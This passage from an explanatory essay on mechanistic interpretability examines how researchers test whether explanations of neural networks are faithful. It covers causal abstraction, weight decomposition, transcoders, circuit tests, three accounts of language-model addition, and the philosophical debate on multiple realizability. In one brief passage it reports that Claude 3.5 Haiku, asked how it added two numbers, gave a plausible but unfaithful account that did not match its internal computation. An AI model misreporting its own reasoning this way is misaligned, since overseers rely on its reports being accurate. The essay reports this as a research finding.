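A natural hypothesis is that a carries the first input and b the second. To test it, we can take the base 0, 1 and the source 1, 1. Replacing the base's first input with the source's gives 1, 1, so the answer should be "true". In the network, the corresponding swap combines a from the source, which is 0.60, with b from the base, which is 0.94. They add up to 1.54, so the answer is "false". But if we rotate the pair a, b back by 20 degrees, we get two new coordinates that equal x₁ and x₂ exactly. Swapping the first of these and rotating forward again gives 0.60 and 1.28, which add up to 1.88, so the answer is "true". The network does keep the two inputs apart, but the first test failed because it swapped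 a instead of the rotated coordinate that equals x₁.

This swap isn't a hard intervention on either neuron, because setting the first new coordinate to 1 changes both a and b to values that depend on x₂. Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues therefore allow interventions that compute a neuron's new rule from its old one, if they behave like hard interventions in two respects. Interventions on different variables must give the same result in either order, and a second intervention on the same variable must override the first.

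For larger networks, nobody knows the right rotation in advance. Distributed alignment search (DAS), introduced by Geiger, Wu and colleagues, finds one by gradient descent, the same process of repeated small corrections used to train networks. The researcher chooses an algorithm, a layer, and how many dimensions each variable gets. For each base and source, DAS rotates the layer's activations, copies the chosen dimensions from the source into the base, rotates back and runs the rest of the network. If the network's answer differs from the one that should result under the algorithm, gradient descent adjusts the rotation but not the network's weights. *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (2025) describes a more general form, in which any learnable function that can be undone may replace the rotation. It also sets aside some dimensions for activity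 irrelevant to the algorithm, much like the leftover group in constructive abstraction.

Geiger, Wu and colleagues trained a simple network on the same-different task until it made no errors, then searched it for the three comparisons. DAS found a rotation with an IIA of 100%. Geiger, Harding and Icard report that no direct grouping of neurons had worked, but that rotating a hidden layer's activations was enough. So the algorithm written by hand into the small network was also found in a trained network, but only after a change of coordinates.

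They also tested whether the stored comparison could be split into representations of the two objects compared. It couldn't, so at that point the network represented the relation "same" or "different" without the objects. In a second experiment, they fine-tuned a language model to judge whether one sentence implies another when the two differ in a single word. DAS again found an alignment with an IIA of 100%, this time for a variable such as "dog implies mammal". But this representation could be split into one for each word, so the model was still carrying both words forward and computed the relation between them later. Relying on the 100% IIA alone would have placed the comparison too early in the network.

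Rotation doesn't always separate the variables a network stores. Geiger, Harding and Icard cite small recurrent networks that read a sequence one symbol at a time, storing a symbol's identity in the direction of a vector and its position in the vector's size, which no rotation can separate. The three researchers know of no such case in a pretrained large language model, and most work on these models assumes that linear maps are enough. Allowing nonlinear maps is risky because, with no restriction on the map, an alignment exists for practically any algorithm that solves the task.

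### Trying the measures on systems with known explanations

In most networks nobody knows the correct explanation, so it is hard to check whether a measure such as IIA can identify it. Méloux, Pimentel and colleagues (2026), in *Validating Causal Abstraction Metrics on Simulated Complex Systems*, assembled ten systems with an agreed explanation. They include a gas of simulated particles, a population of predators and prey, a 1970s microprocessor simulated down to its transistors, and a transformer (the type of network behind language models) compiled from a known program. They paired each correct explanation with deliberately broken versions and tested more than thirty measures. Those that compared only outputs, sensitivity to inputs or information content did not reliably separate good explanations from bad ones. The measures based on causal abstraction did best, but not all of them were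 reliable.

They also built six small cases, each with one subtle fault. IIA detected two of the six. One of the faults it missed was a hidden backup route. According to the explanation, x affects y through m, and two other variables, a and b, have no effect. In fact, y also responded whenever a and b differed, which happened only if someone disturbed them. IIA missed this because it doesn't disturb variables that the explanation omits. Méloux and colleagues propose a measure called the Causal Abstraction Error, which also adds noise to the omitted variables and counts any effect as an error. It detected all six faults, and about 30 interventions were enough for most systems. An explanation that is wrong in only a small fraction of cases takes more interventions to detect, roughly in proportion to how rare those cases are.

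In one of the cases IIA missed, the system computes m = 2x and then z = m + 3, while the faulty explanation has m = 3x and z = ⅔m + 3. The explanation's m is wrong if m has to be the same number in both. But if the alignment map multiplies the system's m by 1.5, the explanation is an exact abstraction, and IIA missed only a difference in units. Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues would obtain that map automatically, by pairing the values that the two models produce on the same input. In another case IIA missed, the system computes y from m and the explanation computes y directly from x. Swapping m should change y in the system but not in the explanation, so by its definition IIA should detect this fault, and the failure may come from the implementation.

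The test on omitted variables also needs care. In the small network, the algorithm omits g₁ to g₄, the neurons that carry out its last comparison. On the input 1, 0, 1, 1, setting g₁ to 0 changes the answer from "no" to "yes". This is no evidence against the three-comparison algorithm, which treats the last comparison as a single step. Noise is a fair test only for parts that an explanation declares irrelevant, so Méloux and colleagues allow a variable to count as internal to a step. Only two of their ten systems have any irrelevant variables, so most of the evidence for this part of their measure comes from the small constructed cases.

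### When two descriptions conflict

On this definition, faithfulness is a relation between a description, a network, an alignment map and a set of interventions. A claim that an explanation is faithful is therefore incomplete unless it gives the map and the interventions. The three comparisons are exactly faithful to the small network if B₁ corresponds to h₁ and h₂ and the interventions are swaps between the sixteen inputs. Mapping B₁ to h₁ alone lowers the agreement to 69%, and if the interventions also include forcing both neurons to 1, the description fails in some cases. Geiger, Wu and colleagues likewise say that a network implements an algorithm only relative to a specific alignment.

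Researchers also haven't agreed on how strict the relation should be. Lorenz and Tull (2026), in *Causal and Compositional Abstraction*, bring the main versions into one mathematical framework and find no consensus about which suits which situation. They add a stronger version, in which each rule of the algorithm must correspond to particular components of the network, and matching the effects of interventions isn't enough. In the small network, each rule does correspond to particular neurons, with two for each of the first two comparisons and the remaining five for the last.

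Rubenstein and colleagues hold that causal models of one system at different levels should agree about the effects of interventions. By this standard, descriptions of a network at two levels can involve different parts and steps and still be compatible, as long as they predict the same results for each intervention on the network.

The small network can also be described as counting the mismatched pairs and answering "no" if there is exactly one. The count is h₁ + h₂ + h₃ + h₄, so all four neurons form one group, and the algorithm has one intermediate variable, while the three comparisons have two. This description is also a constructive abstraction. Adding the two mismatches together is harmless, unlike adding LDL to HDL, because the answer doesn't depend on which pair is mismatched. Whatever states we swap into the four neurons, the count and the three comparisons predict the same answer.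 If we swap only h₁ and h₂, the three comparisons predict the result and the count alone makes no prediction, so the two don't disagree. Rubenstein and colleagues prove that exact transformations can be chained. Since the count is an exact account of the three comparisons, and they are an exact account of the network, the count is also an exact account of the network.

The claim that h₁ and h₂ carry x₁ does conflict with the three comparisons, because the swap from 0, 0, 0, 0 into 1, 1, 0, 0 should produce "no" on one account and "yes" on the other. The circuit without g₃ and g₄ agrees with the full network if only "yes" and "no" count as the result, but conflicts with it if the exact output counts.

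Two descriptions can both be false and still pass this test if they make the same wrong prediction. They can also pass because they make predictions about entirely different interventions, for instance when one algorithm's variables are all in an early layer and the other's are all in a late one.

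## How faithfulness is tested for weights, features and circuits

Causal abstraction applies to any pair of levels, but most researchers who call an explanation faithful have used a narrower test that suits the parts they work with. When they split up a network's weights, they check that the pieces add up to the original weights. When they look for features, they check that the features can reproduce the network's activations. When they isolate a circuit, they check that it still gives the full network's answers with the rest of the network switched off. An explanation can pass any one of these tests and still be wrong about the network's steps.

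### Weights that add up

Parameter decomposition splits a network's weights into pieces in an attempt to find its mechanisms. *Stochastic Parameter Decomposition* (Bushnaq, Braun and Sharkey, 2025) sets three requirements for the pieces: they should add up to the original weights, the network should need as few of them as possible for any one input, and each should be simple. The paper calls only the first requirement "faithfulness", and measures it by the average squared difference between each original weight and the sum of the pieces' weights in the same position. Each piece is a rank-one matrix, which computes a single weighted sum of a layer's inputs and passes it to the layer's neurons in fixed proportions.

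The small network's first weight matrix, W₁, splits into two such pieces, one for each pair. It also splits into three pieces that don't correspond to the pairs.

| Split | Piece reads | Adds it to | Subtracts it from |
|---|---|---|---|
| By pairs | x₁ − x₂ | h₁ | h₂ |
| By pairs | x₃ − x₄ | h₃ | h₄ |
| Across pairs | x₁ − x₃ | h₁ | h₂ |
| Across pairs | x₂ − x₄ | h₃ | h₄ |
| Across pairs | x₃ − x₂ | h₁ and h₃ | h₂ and h₄ |

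Both splits add up to W₁ exactly. In the split across pairs, the last piece corrects the other two. For h₁, for example, it adds x₃ − x₂ to x₁ − x₃, which gives x₁ − x₂. But without this correction the network still gives exactly its usual output on all sixteen inputs, so a researcher might drop the last piece as unnecessary. That would leave the false algorithm that compares x₁ with x₃.

The sum test is also easy to pass, since any set of pieces will pass if you add another piece containing whatever is missing. Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues (2026) add such a piece in *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* to guarantee the correct sum. They call a decomposition with the correct sum "parameter-faithful" and add a separate requirement, mechanistic faithfulness. For any given input, removing the unimportant pieces in any combination, wholly or partly, must not change the output.

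The split across pairs fails this requirement. On the input 1, 0, 1, 1, the answer is correctly "no" with the correcting piece at full strength or switched off. But at half strength, h₁ and h₄ are both 0.5, so p and q are equal and the answer becomes "yes". The split by pairs passes. When a pair matches, its piece is zero, so its strength makes no difference. When both pairs differ, removing both pieces leaves the answer at "yes", but removing only one changes it to "no". Both pieces therefore count as important under the requirement, though neither would under a test that only removed them together.

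A real network has too many combinations to try them all. The 2025 method tried random ones, and the 2026 method also searches for the most damaging one. Bushnaq and colleagues applied the 2026 method to a four-layer language model with 67 million parameters. This produced about 10,000 pieces in use, of which the model needed an average of 205 at each position in a text. The table gives the model's prediction error on new text, where lower is better, and the share of the original model's training compute at which it had the same error.

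| Pieces switched on | Error | Share of training compute |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | 2.71 | 100% |
| All pieces | 2.72 | 82% |
| Important pieces, the rest at random strengths | 2.84 | 27% |
| Important pieces only | 2.94 | 12% |

The pieces come close to adding up to the original weights even without the extra piece that makes the sum exact. But using only the pieces that are supposed to be sufficient for each input gives a much weaker model. Removing the wrong set of supposedly unimportant pieces does even more damage and can ruin the output. In a search for such sets, the output diverged from the original by 0.83 on a standard measure (KL divergence) after 20 steps, and by 40 after 320 steps.

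Bushnaq and colleagues don't think a decomposition should have to withstand every such attack, because a search can exploit faint noise in parts of the network that play almost no role. They say they have no fully satisfying answer to how much robustness is enough, but suggest considering the removals someone would realistically make. Whether a decomposition counts as faithful then depends on which interventions are considered, as in causal abstraction.

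### Features that reproduce activations

A sparse autoencoder is a small network that researchers train on another network's activations. It converts an activation vector into a long list of feature values, nearly all of them zero, and rebuilds the vector by adding up fixed directions, each multiplied by its feature's value. Training reduces the rebuilding error while penalising active features. Researchers judge the autoencoder by the remaining error and by how much worse the original network performs when they replace its real activations with the rebuilt ones. Bushnaq and colleagues cite a sparse autoencoder with 16 million features for a single layer of GPT-4. With the rebuilt activations in that layer, the model performed about as well as one trained with a tenth of the compute.

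Good reconstruction doesn't show which features a network has. Suppose we train a sparse autoencoder on the first hidden layer of the small network. With four features, it can use one for each neuron. With eight, it can use one for each nonzero state of the layer, such as "x₁ is larger than x₂ and the second pair matches". Both versions reconstruct the activations perfectly, but the first has an average of 1 active feature per input and the second has 0.75, so the second has a lower sparsity penalty. In the second version, six features represent "first pair differs" instead of two.

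This is called feature splitting, and Bushnaq and colleagues observed it in their language model. They trained transcoders, which are closely related to sparse autoencoders, with about 4,000 and 32,000 available features, and the number in use grew roughly in proportion to the number available. They also checked that the larger sets split earlier features rather than finding new ones. The number of weight pieces in use, however, stayed between 6,500 and 7,000 while the number available grew eightfold. Bushnaq and colleagues developed the weight-based method themselves, and their comparison shows that its pieces don't multiply in the same way, but not that the pieces are the right ones.

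Whether splitting makes an explanation unfaithful depends on what the explanation claims. All eight features correctly describe the states of the small network's first hidden layer. They would be misleading as a list of the parts the next layer uses, because that layer adds h₁ and h₂ in the same way regardless of the second pair.

A transcoder predicts a layer's output from its input, whereas a sparse autoencoder rebuilds activations at a single point. The layer is usually an MLP (multi-layer perceptron), a block of ordinary neurons that alternates with attention layers in a transformer. *Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits* (2024) reported that transcoders did at least as well as sparse autoencoders on sparsity, faithfulness and interpretability in models of up to 1.4 billion parameters. They also made it much easier to trace how one feature affects another. But Olah (2025)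 points out in *A Toy Model of Mechanistic (Un)Faithfulness* that researchers had moved from modelling what a network represents to modelling how it computes. This means a transcoder can give the right outputs by a method the layer doesn't use.

Olah's example is a layer that takes a list of numbers and returns their absolute values. For each number x it uses two neurons and computes

|x| = ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x),

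which is also how the small network measures the difference within a pair. Most of the training inputs are random lists, and a transcoder trained only on those finds the same two-neuron solution. Olah then made one particular list, with 1 in the first three places and 0 everywhere else, account for 5% of the training data. The transcoder learned a new feature that responds to this list and outputs all three 1s at once. Its other features shifted so that they stayed off for that list.

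The transcoder has memorised this list, which the layer itself processes like any other, because the penalty on active features is smaller for one feature than for three. Their outputs match on the training data but differ when the input changes slightly. If we raise the first number slightly, only the first output of the real layer should rise. In the transcoder, the memorising feature becomes more active and raises all three outputs.

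This suggests training the transcoder to match the layer's Jacobian (the table of how much each output changes when each input changes slightly) as well as its outputs. In the toy model, this removed the memorising feature, though some other features remained slightly wrong. Olah doubts that an exact match is desirable in a real network, where neurons shared between features add small effects that nobody would want to model. The note describes its results as preliminary, but one clear case is enough to show that accurate outputs and understandable features don't guarantee the right mechanism, even for a single layer.

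### The replacement model comes first

*Circuit Tracing* introduced a method for following a language model's computation on a single prompt. The method replaces the model's MLPs with a cross-layer transcoder, whose features each read from one layer and can contribute to the outputs of that layer and all later ones. An attribution graph then shows which features in this replacement model influenced which others in producing the output.

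An attribution graph therefore describes the replacement model, and it describes the original network only if the two work in the same way. It is also an incomplete description of the replacement model. Bushnaq and colleagues, who draw similar graphs for their weight pieces, note that nobody can compute the output from the graph alone. The graph records how strongly one part influenced another but not the rule that connects them.

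*Cross-Layer Transcoders are incentivized to learn Unfaithful Circuits* tests the first assumption on a hand-built network much like the small one here. That network also takes two pairs of inputs, but outputs "true" only if the two inputs in each pair differ. Four neurons in its first layer detect the ways in which a pair can differ, and one neuron in the second layer combines their results. A cross-layer transcoder trained on all sixteen input combinations reproduced both layers perfectly but used no features in the second layer. Eight features in the first layer served as a lookup table and wrote the final answer directly. A transcoder with separate features for each layer kept both steps.

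Cutting the connection between the layers of the real network destroys the answer, so the second step depends on the first. The cross-layer transcoder's penalty favored leaving this dependence out. The penalty is based on the length of all of a feature's output vectors joined together, so once a feature is active, writing to more layers adds little to it. Four equal vectors from one feature incur only twice the penalty of a single vector, whereas four separate features would incur four times the penalty.

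The same study looked for signs of this in language models. In GPT-2 small, a cross-layer transcoder often had more than three times as many active features in the first layer as in later ones, while separate transcoders spread them evenly. The two methods also gave different explanations of how Gemma-2-2B, a small Google model, continues the text of a standard software licence with the word "sell". The separate transcoders found general features for present-tense verbs combined with features for words about selling, while the cross-layer transcoder suggested pure memorisation. Suppressing the verb features made the model predict "selling" instead of "sell" in the real licence, and pushed it towards words such as "publishing" and "printing" in an invented one. The model therefore seems to use something general. According to the study, the cross-layer version could still be right about this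 text, since nobody knows the true circuit.

In the discussion accompanying the study, one reader suggested testing the toy transcoder on inputs other than the sixteen, and said they cared about faithfulness only as a guide to behaviour on new inputs. The reply was that two networks could multiply any numbers correctly, one by repeated addition and the other by the method taught in school. No new input would distinguish them, though an intervention on an intermediate result could. The reader's standard is enough for predicting outputs, but not for editing the network or knowing whether it takes an intermediate step.

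Replacement models can also give results that differ from earlier work on circuits. Goodfire's *Replicating Circuit Tracing for a Simple Mechanism* examined how GPT-2 judges whether one number is greater than another. The mechanism it found differed from the one researchers had identified in 2023 in the model's own components.

### Circuits that work alone

For a circuit, the usual test is to switch off everything else and see how much of the behaviour survives. *How Far Can Observation Take Us* gives a strict version, in which the circuit and the full network must produce the same output for every input in a stated set. In language models, researchers usually accept partial agreement. Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues (2024), in *Arithmetic Without Algorithms*, score a circuit c as

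F(c) = (NL(c) − NL(∅)) / (NL(M) − NL(∅)).

NL is the score that the model gives the correct answer, divided by the highest score it gives any answer. M is the whole model, and ∅ is the model with every component switched off, which here means fixed at its average activation over all arithmetic prompts. A circuit scores 0 if it does no better than ∅ and 1 if it does as well as the whole model. Their circuit for the four basic operations in Llama3-8B scored 0.96 on average. They tested it only on prompts that the full model answers correctly, so this figure doesn't measure whether the circuit would reproduce the model's mistakes.

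The way of switching parts off can decide the result. The small network without g₃ and g₄ gave the right answers, but its output for "no" was 1 instead of 0.01. That was with both neurons at zero. Their average over the sixteen inputs is 0.5 each, and if we fix them there, the output is

ReLU(|p − q| − 0.99 × (0.5 + 0.5)) = ReLU(|p − q| − 0.99),

which is exactly the full network's output on every input. On this test the two neurons seem to do nothing, although they vary from input to input and the intact network uses their values. They only appear to be idle because a constant happens to do the same job on these sixteen inputs.

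The result also depends on what counts as a part. In the small network, no whole layer can be left out, but two neurons can. If the parts are connections, we can separate effects that travel through the same neuron. For example, on the input 1, 0, 1, 1, switching off h₁ changes the answer from "no" to "yes". Cutting only its connection to g₁ does the same, but cutting only its connection to g₃ raises the output from 0.01 to 1 and leaves the answer at "no". A circuit made of neurons includes h₁ but does not show which of its connections matters for the answer.

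Nikankin and colleagues found something similar in Llama3-8B. They could describe a single circuit for arithmetic when its parts were whole MLPs and attention heads, which move information from one position in the text to another. When they looked at individual neurons, about 45% of the important ones for each operation were specific to that operation, so they treated the circuit as four, one for each operation. About 200 neurons in each of the middle and late MLPs, 1.5% of the total, were enough for a high score. It is therefore correct to say both that addition and subtraction use the same circuit at the level of heads and MLPs and that they use different circuits at the level of neurons.

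Attention heads may not be the right units for describing a circuit either. Bushnaq and colleagues found that every query and key piece they examined in one attention layer spanned more than one head, which suggests that heads work together on some tasks. If so, a circuit that includes or excludes whole heads can score well without isolating any one computation. Choosing connections by weight size is no more reliable. According to a note in the Transformer Circuits Thread, Anthropic's interpretability research series, helpful and harmful weights occur at every size.

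### Three accounts of how language models add

Addition is a good test of how these methods compare, because researchers have explained it in three ways. In *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025) studied GPT-J, Pythia-6.9B and Llama3.1-8B on all 10,000 sums of two whole numbers from 0 to 99. The models got 80.5%, 77.2% and 98.0% right, respectively.

They found that these models represent a number as both a position on a line and positions on four circles, with periods of 2, 5, 10 and 100, and they call the combined shape a helix. Each circle works like a clock face. On the circle with period 10, the numbers 6, 36 and 96 share one position, so this circle gives the last digit. To add 36 and 59, a model can turn each hand forward by 59. On the circle with period 10, moving 9 places from 6 leads to 5, and on the circle with period 100, moving 59 places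 from 36 leads to 95.

"Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition" tests whether GPT-J uses a helix to represent numbers when it adds. It changes the first number in a sum, then replaces the activations for the new number with the values the helix predicts for the original one. At the best layer, this raised the score of the original answer by 7.21, compared with 8.34 for the original number's real activations and 6.13 for a PCA fit of the same size. A helix fitted to the numbers in shuffled order had no such effect.

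In their account, attention heads bring the two helices together at the end of the prompt, MLPs 14 to 18 build the helix for the sum, and MLPs 19 to 27 turn it into an answer. They also modelled the inputs of the 4,587 most important neurons, 1% of the total, as combinations of these circles and lines. Replacing the real inputs with the modelled ones preserved about 75% of the performance. They suspect that the model computes the helix for the sum using trigonometric identities such as cos(a + b) = cos(a)cos(b) − sin(a)sin(b), but could not isolate this step.

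Nikankin and colleagues had already studied two of the same models, GPT-J and Pythia-6.9B, along with two Llama 3 models, and concluded that the models don't use a single coherent algorithm for arithmetic. On their account, each important neuron applies a simple rule, or heuristic, and many such rules together favour the right answer. For example, one neuron in Llama3-8B responds when the answer to a subtraction is between 150 and 180, and raises the scores of numbers in that range. The researchers matched 91% of the top 3,200 neurons for each arithmetic operation to such a rule.

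They then switched off all the neurons for one rule at a time. Accuracy fell by an average of 29% from 95% on prompts that the rule covers, and by less on other prompts. When they chose neurons using all the rules that apply to a given prompt, switching off 25 per layer was enough to bring the accuracy of Pythia-6.9B close to zero. This is good evidence that the neurons matter and that the rules correctly predict on which prompts, but weaker evidence that no larger pattern connects them.

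The third account is based on attribution graphs from a cross-layer transcoder for Claude 3.5 Haiku, an Anthropic model. For 36 + 59, one path estimates that the sum is near 92, another computes from the digits 6 and 9 that it ends in 5, and together they give 95. When asked how it got the answer, the model gave a plausible but unfaithful explanation, the school method of carrying the 1.

The same 6-and-9 feature is active when the model completes a citation to volume 36 of the journal *Polymer* with the year 1995. Replacing that feature with the one for 9 and 9 changed the prediction to 1998. Because this intervention was made in the network itself, it provides evidence for the last-digit path that the graph alone could not.

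| Account | Main parts | Intervention | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Helix (GPT-J) | Directions in activations | Replace a number's activations with fitted values | 86% of the effect of the real activations |
| Heuristics (Llama3-8B) | Neurons | Switch off the neurons for one rule | Accuracy on matching prompts falls by 29% on average |
| Two paths (Claude 3.5 Haiku) | Transcoder features | Swap one last-digit feature for another | 1995 becomes 1998 |

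Each of these percentages measures something different, so they can't be ranked against one another. Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025), in *Evaluating Explanations*, note that the field lacks a common framework for comparing methods across many tasks. For the addition task, comparing what each account predicts for the same intervention is more useful than comparing the percentages.

The two accounts predict the same result for the swap in Claude 3.5 Haiku. Replacing 6 with 9 moves the hand three places further around the circle with period 10, so the sum ends in 8. Neurons with rules for last digits would also favour 8. A single neuron can also count as evidence for both accounts. A neuron that follows the circle with period 10 receives an input of 1 at its preferred last digit, 0.81 one digit away and 0.31 two digits away. If it fires only when its input is above 0.9, it also follows a rule such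 as "the answer ends in 5".

Rules about ranges could in principle distinguish the two accounts. A neuron that followed only the circle with period 100 and fired for answers from 150 to 180 would also fire from 50 to 80, but a neuron that followed a range rule would not. However, Kantamneni and Tegmark's model of a neuron also includes straight-line terms and several circles, which together can produce a single range. Finding a neuron that fires for only one range would therefore rule out only the simplest version of the helix account.

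Later work has reduced the disagreement between these accounts. In *Arithmetic in the Wild*, Feucht, Haklay and colleagues (2026) studied how Llama-3.1-8B answers questions such as which month comes six months after August. The model adds 6 and 8 to get 14, then converts the result to February, rather than using a circle with twelve positions. The researchers traced the addition to 28 neurons in layer 18, about 0.2% of that layer's MLP. These neurons are also used for other kinds of addition, and they fall into separate groups, each computing the sum for a circle with a different period, such as 2, 5 or 10.

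Goodfire's *A Geometric Calculator Inside a Neural Network*, a plain-language account of the same research, reports that turning all the circles together changes the month the model predicts. The experiment made the circles many times larger than they naturally are, and Goodfire calls the evidence compelling but incomplete. A circle with period 100 already distinguishes every number below 100, but Goodfire suggests that a model would also use circles with shorter periods because they separate neighbouring numbers much more reliably. For example, 17 is only 3.6 degrees from 16 and 18 on the circle with period 100, but half a turn from them on the circle with period 2.

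The groups support the helix account's choice of periods and the view that a few neurons do much of the computation. They are evidence against treating the neurons' rules as unrelated, at least in this layer of this model. A further test would be to switch off the groups for periods 2 and 10 but leave the group for period 5 on. If the groups work as described, the model should still compute the sum's remainder when divided by 5, so most of its errors should be multiples of 5. There would be no reason to expect that pattern if the rules were unrelated.

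## Multiple realizability: one algorithm in many different networks

The three accounts of addition come from different language models, so they could describe different neurons and features even if all the models add in the same way. Networks trained separately almost never have the same weights. If they can still carry out the same algorithm, an account of one network may be true of another at one level but false at a lower one.

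Philosophers of mind have debated a similar situation, which they call multiple realizability, since the 1960s. A lower-level state realizes a higher-level state if, in that system, being in the lower-level state is enough to be in the higher-level one. The small network contains an example of multiple realizability, since two different states of h₁ and h₂ both give B₁ the value "different".

### The argument from octopuses

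Hilary Putnam's target in 1967 was the identity theory, which holds that every kind of mental state is identical to some kind of brain state. Pain, for example, might be the firing of certain nerve fibres. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Multiple Realizability* sets out the argument as two premises and a conclusion:

1. Different kinds of physical state can realize at least some kinds of mental state.
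2. If different kinds of physical state can realize a mental kind, that mental kind is not identical to any one of them.
3. So at least some mental kinds are not identical to any one physical kind.

The conclusion follows, so any dispute has to be about the premises. Putnam supported premise 1 by pointing to the range of animals that seem to feel pain. An identity theorist has to find a physical state that mammals, reptiles and octopuses are in whenever they are in pain, and that no creature incapable of pain could be in. The theory covers every mental kind, so a single exception refutes it. Its defenders also held that the identities follow from laws of nature, so merely possible creatures, such as robots that feel pain with silicon circuits, can be counterexamples too.

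In 1974, Jerry Fodor extended the argument from mental states to whole sciences. He called a property a "kind" if it appears in a science's laws, and held that reducing psychology to physics requires matching each psychological kind with a physical kind that always accompanies it as a matter of law. If pain has many realizers, its only physical match is a list: this state in humans, or that state in reptiles, or another in octopuses. Fodor denied that such a list is a kind. He concluded that psychology doesn't reduce to physics, even though each individual pain is a physical event.

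Zenon Pylyshyn later gave an example of what a purely physical account would miss. An American sees a car crash, takes out a phone and dials 9, then 1. Anyone who knows what this person saw and intends can predict that the next digit will be 1. But a nervous system could store the emergency number in countless ways, and countless muscle movements would dial it, so a description of one person's nerves and muscles wouldn't yield the general rule that Americans who want to report an emergency dial 911.

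### Jade and corkscrews

Kim (1992), in *Multiple Realization and the Metaphysics of Reduction*, accepted for the sake of argument that mental states have many realizers, and concluded that this is a problem for psychology. He compared mental states to jade, which turned out to be two minerals, jadeite and nephrite, with different molecular structures. Suppose millions of samples fit the claim "jade is green", but we find from the records that all of them were jadeite. We would then have no evidence about the colour of nephrite, so the claim would no longer be well confirmed.

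Kim traced the problem to the mixed class. If observing one kind of member could confirm a statement about the whole class, then observing green emeralds would confirm that everything that is either an emerald or a raven is green, and therefore that ravens are green. Observations of African emeralds do support claims about emeralds elsewhere, because emeralds resemble one another in the relevant respects.

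Kim argued that if pain has unrelated physical bases in humans and Martians, what we learn about human pain gives us no reason to expect the same of Martians. Kim also argued, more directly, that sciences group things by their causal powers, and that each instance of pain has exactly the causal powers of the state that realizes it. If those states have different powers, so do the pains, and "pain" isn't a scientific kind. Kim compared it to jade, which is two different minerals, and wrote, "There are no scientific theories of jade, and we don't need any". That leaves "local reductions" of pain, one for each species or type of structure. Kim's exclusion argument is a separate one, about whether mental states cause anything that their physical bases don't already cause.

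Temperature is a problem for both Fodor and Kim. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, it is realized differently in a gas, a solid and a vacuum, which has no molecules. Yet its reduction to physics at the molecular level is a textbook success, so having many realizers doesn't prevent reduction. It doesn't prevent reliable generalization either, since heat flows from the hotter body to the colder one whatever they are made of. Brittleness supports Kim better. Colin Klein points out that discoveries about brittle steel rarely apply to brittle glass. There seems to be no general rule, so one has to find out for each kind how far its generalizations extend.

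Lawrence Shapiro attacked the first premise instead. He argued that a steel corkscrew and an aluminium one are not different realizations in any interesting sense, because the metal makes no difference to how they remove corks. If two supposed realizers don't differ in the properties that matter for the job, there is only one realization. If they do differ, they are two kinds of thing, and the laws that cover both are "numbingly dull", such as the law that mousetraps can catch mice.

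Shapiro and Thomas Polger later required that genuine cases of multiple realizability be "differently the same", meaning that the things compared do the same job but differ in the features that let them do it. The camera-like eyes of vertebrates and the compound eyes of insects fail this test. They do the same job in the same way when described coarsely, but a finer description shows that they respond to different light, so they do different jobs. William Bechtel and Jennifer Mundale make the related complaint that philosophers describe mental states coarsely and brain states finely, which makes multiple realization look more common than it is.

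Ken Aizawa replies that realizers can differ and still produce the same result if their differences cancel out. For instance, doubling both voltage and resistance leaves an electric current unchanged. Carrie Figdor points to brain-imaging studies in which the same task activates different areas in different people, or in one person on different occasions. Aizawa and Carl Gillett add that when scientists find several mechanisms behind one psychological kind, they sometimes split the kind and sometimes keep it, depending on what they need to explain. These replies make multiple realization plausible, but they don't remove the need to check each case for irrelevant differences.

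### Variety that changes nothing

Neural networks can differ in many ways that don't affect what they compute. If we reorder the 16 neurons of a single layer and move their connections along with them, the network still computes the same thing. There are 16! orderings, so about 2.1 × 10¹³ weight settings perform the same computation. The small network has two hidden layers of four neurons each, which gives 4! × 4! = 576 equivalent settings.

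Networks that implement the same algorithm can also differ in scale. If we double the weights into h₁ and halve the weights out of it, the neuron's activation doubles, but its effect on the next layer stays the same. This is a compensating difference of the kind Aizawa describes. Any positive factor works in place of two, so there are infinitely many such differences. In layers without ReLU, we can also rotate the activations, as in the earlier network that stored its two inputs at an angle of 20 degrees.

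Whittington and Dorrell (2026), in *How much neuroscience does a neuroscientist need to know?*, call these changes symmetries and argue that simple practical constraints remove many of them. A penalty on activity or connection strength removes the freedom to change scale. In the small network, doubling the weights into h₁ and halving those out of it raises the sum of their squares from 5 to 8.75, so training that penalises large weights would avoid this change. Requiring activity to be non-negative, as ReLU does, limits rotation. A penalty on long connections makes the order of the neurons matter, because placing neurons with similar functions close together reduces the penalty.

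These constraints can also affect which algorithm a network learns. Whittington and Dorrell discuss a task with four data points in which one input separates the two classes. A network uses that input directly, with two neurons, if it separates the classes by a large distance, but gives each data point its own neuron if the distance is small. They show that the penalty on the weights alone can explain the switch. Counting weight settings therefore overstates how much variety to expect in trained networks.

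### Varying one weight in the small network

Other differences between networks can't be undone by reordering, rescaling or rotating. The small network subtracts 0.99 times the sum of p and q. Let us replace 0.99 with a number w, so that

y = ReLU(|p − q| − w(p + q)).

When neither pair differs, y is 0. When exactly one pair differs, y is 1 − w, which is positive if w < 1. When both differ, the sum is −2w, so y is 0 if w ≥ 0. The network therefore gives the right answer on all sixteen inputs for any w with 0 ≤ w < 1. Setting w to 0 is equivalent to removing g₃ and g₄.

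| Input or intervention | w = 0.99 | w = 0.01 |
|---|---|---|
| The sixteen inputs of 0s and 1s | all correct | all correct |
| Swaps of h₁ and h₂, or of h₃ and h₄, between those inputs | as the three comparisons predict | as the three comparisons predict |
| 1, 0, 0.9, 0 | yes | no |
| Random numbers between 0 and 1 | "yes" on 99.3% | "no" on 98.7% |
| 1, 0, 1, 1 with g₁ at half strength | yes | no |

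On the input 1, 0, 0.9, 0, p is 1 and q is 0.9. With w at 0.99 the sum is 0.1 − 1.881 = −1.781, and with w at 0.01 it is 0.1 − 0.019 = 0.081. In general, the answer is "no" when the smaller difference is less than (1 − w)/(1 + w) of the larger. That fraction is 1/199 for the original network and 99/101 for the other, so the other network in effect tests whether the two pairs differ by the same amount. When the inputs are 0s and 1s, this is true exactly when both pairs differ or both match. On random inputs, the two networks disagree 98% of the time.

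This is what Kim's objection predicts. Suppose someone studied only networks with w near 0.99 and concluded that any network making the three comparisons answers "yes" whenever both pairs differ. On inputs between 0 and 1, that would be as unsafe as inferring the colour of nephrite from that of jadeite. If the inputs are only 0s and 1s, the conclusion is safe for every w in the range, for the reason the calculation above gives, and drawing it is like generalizing from African emeralds to other emeralds.

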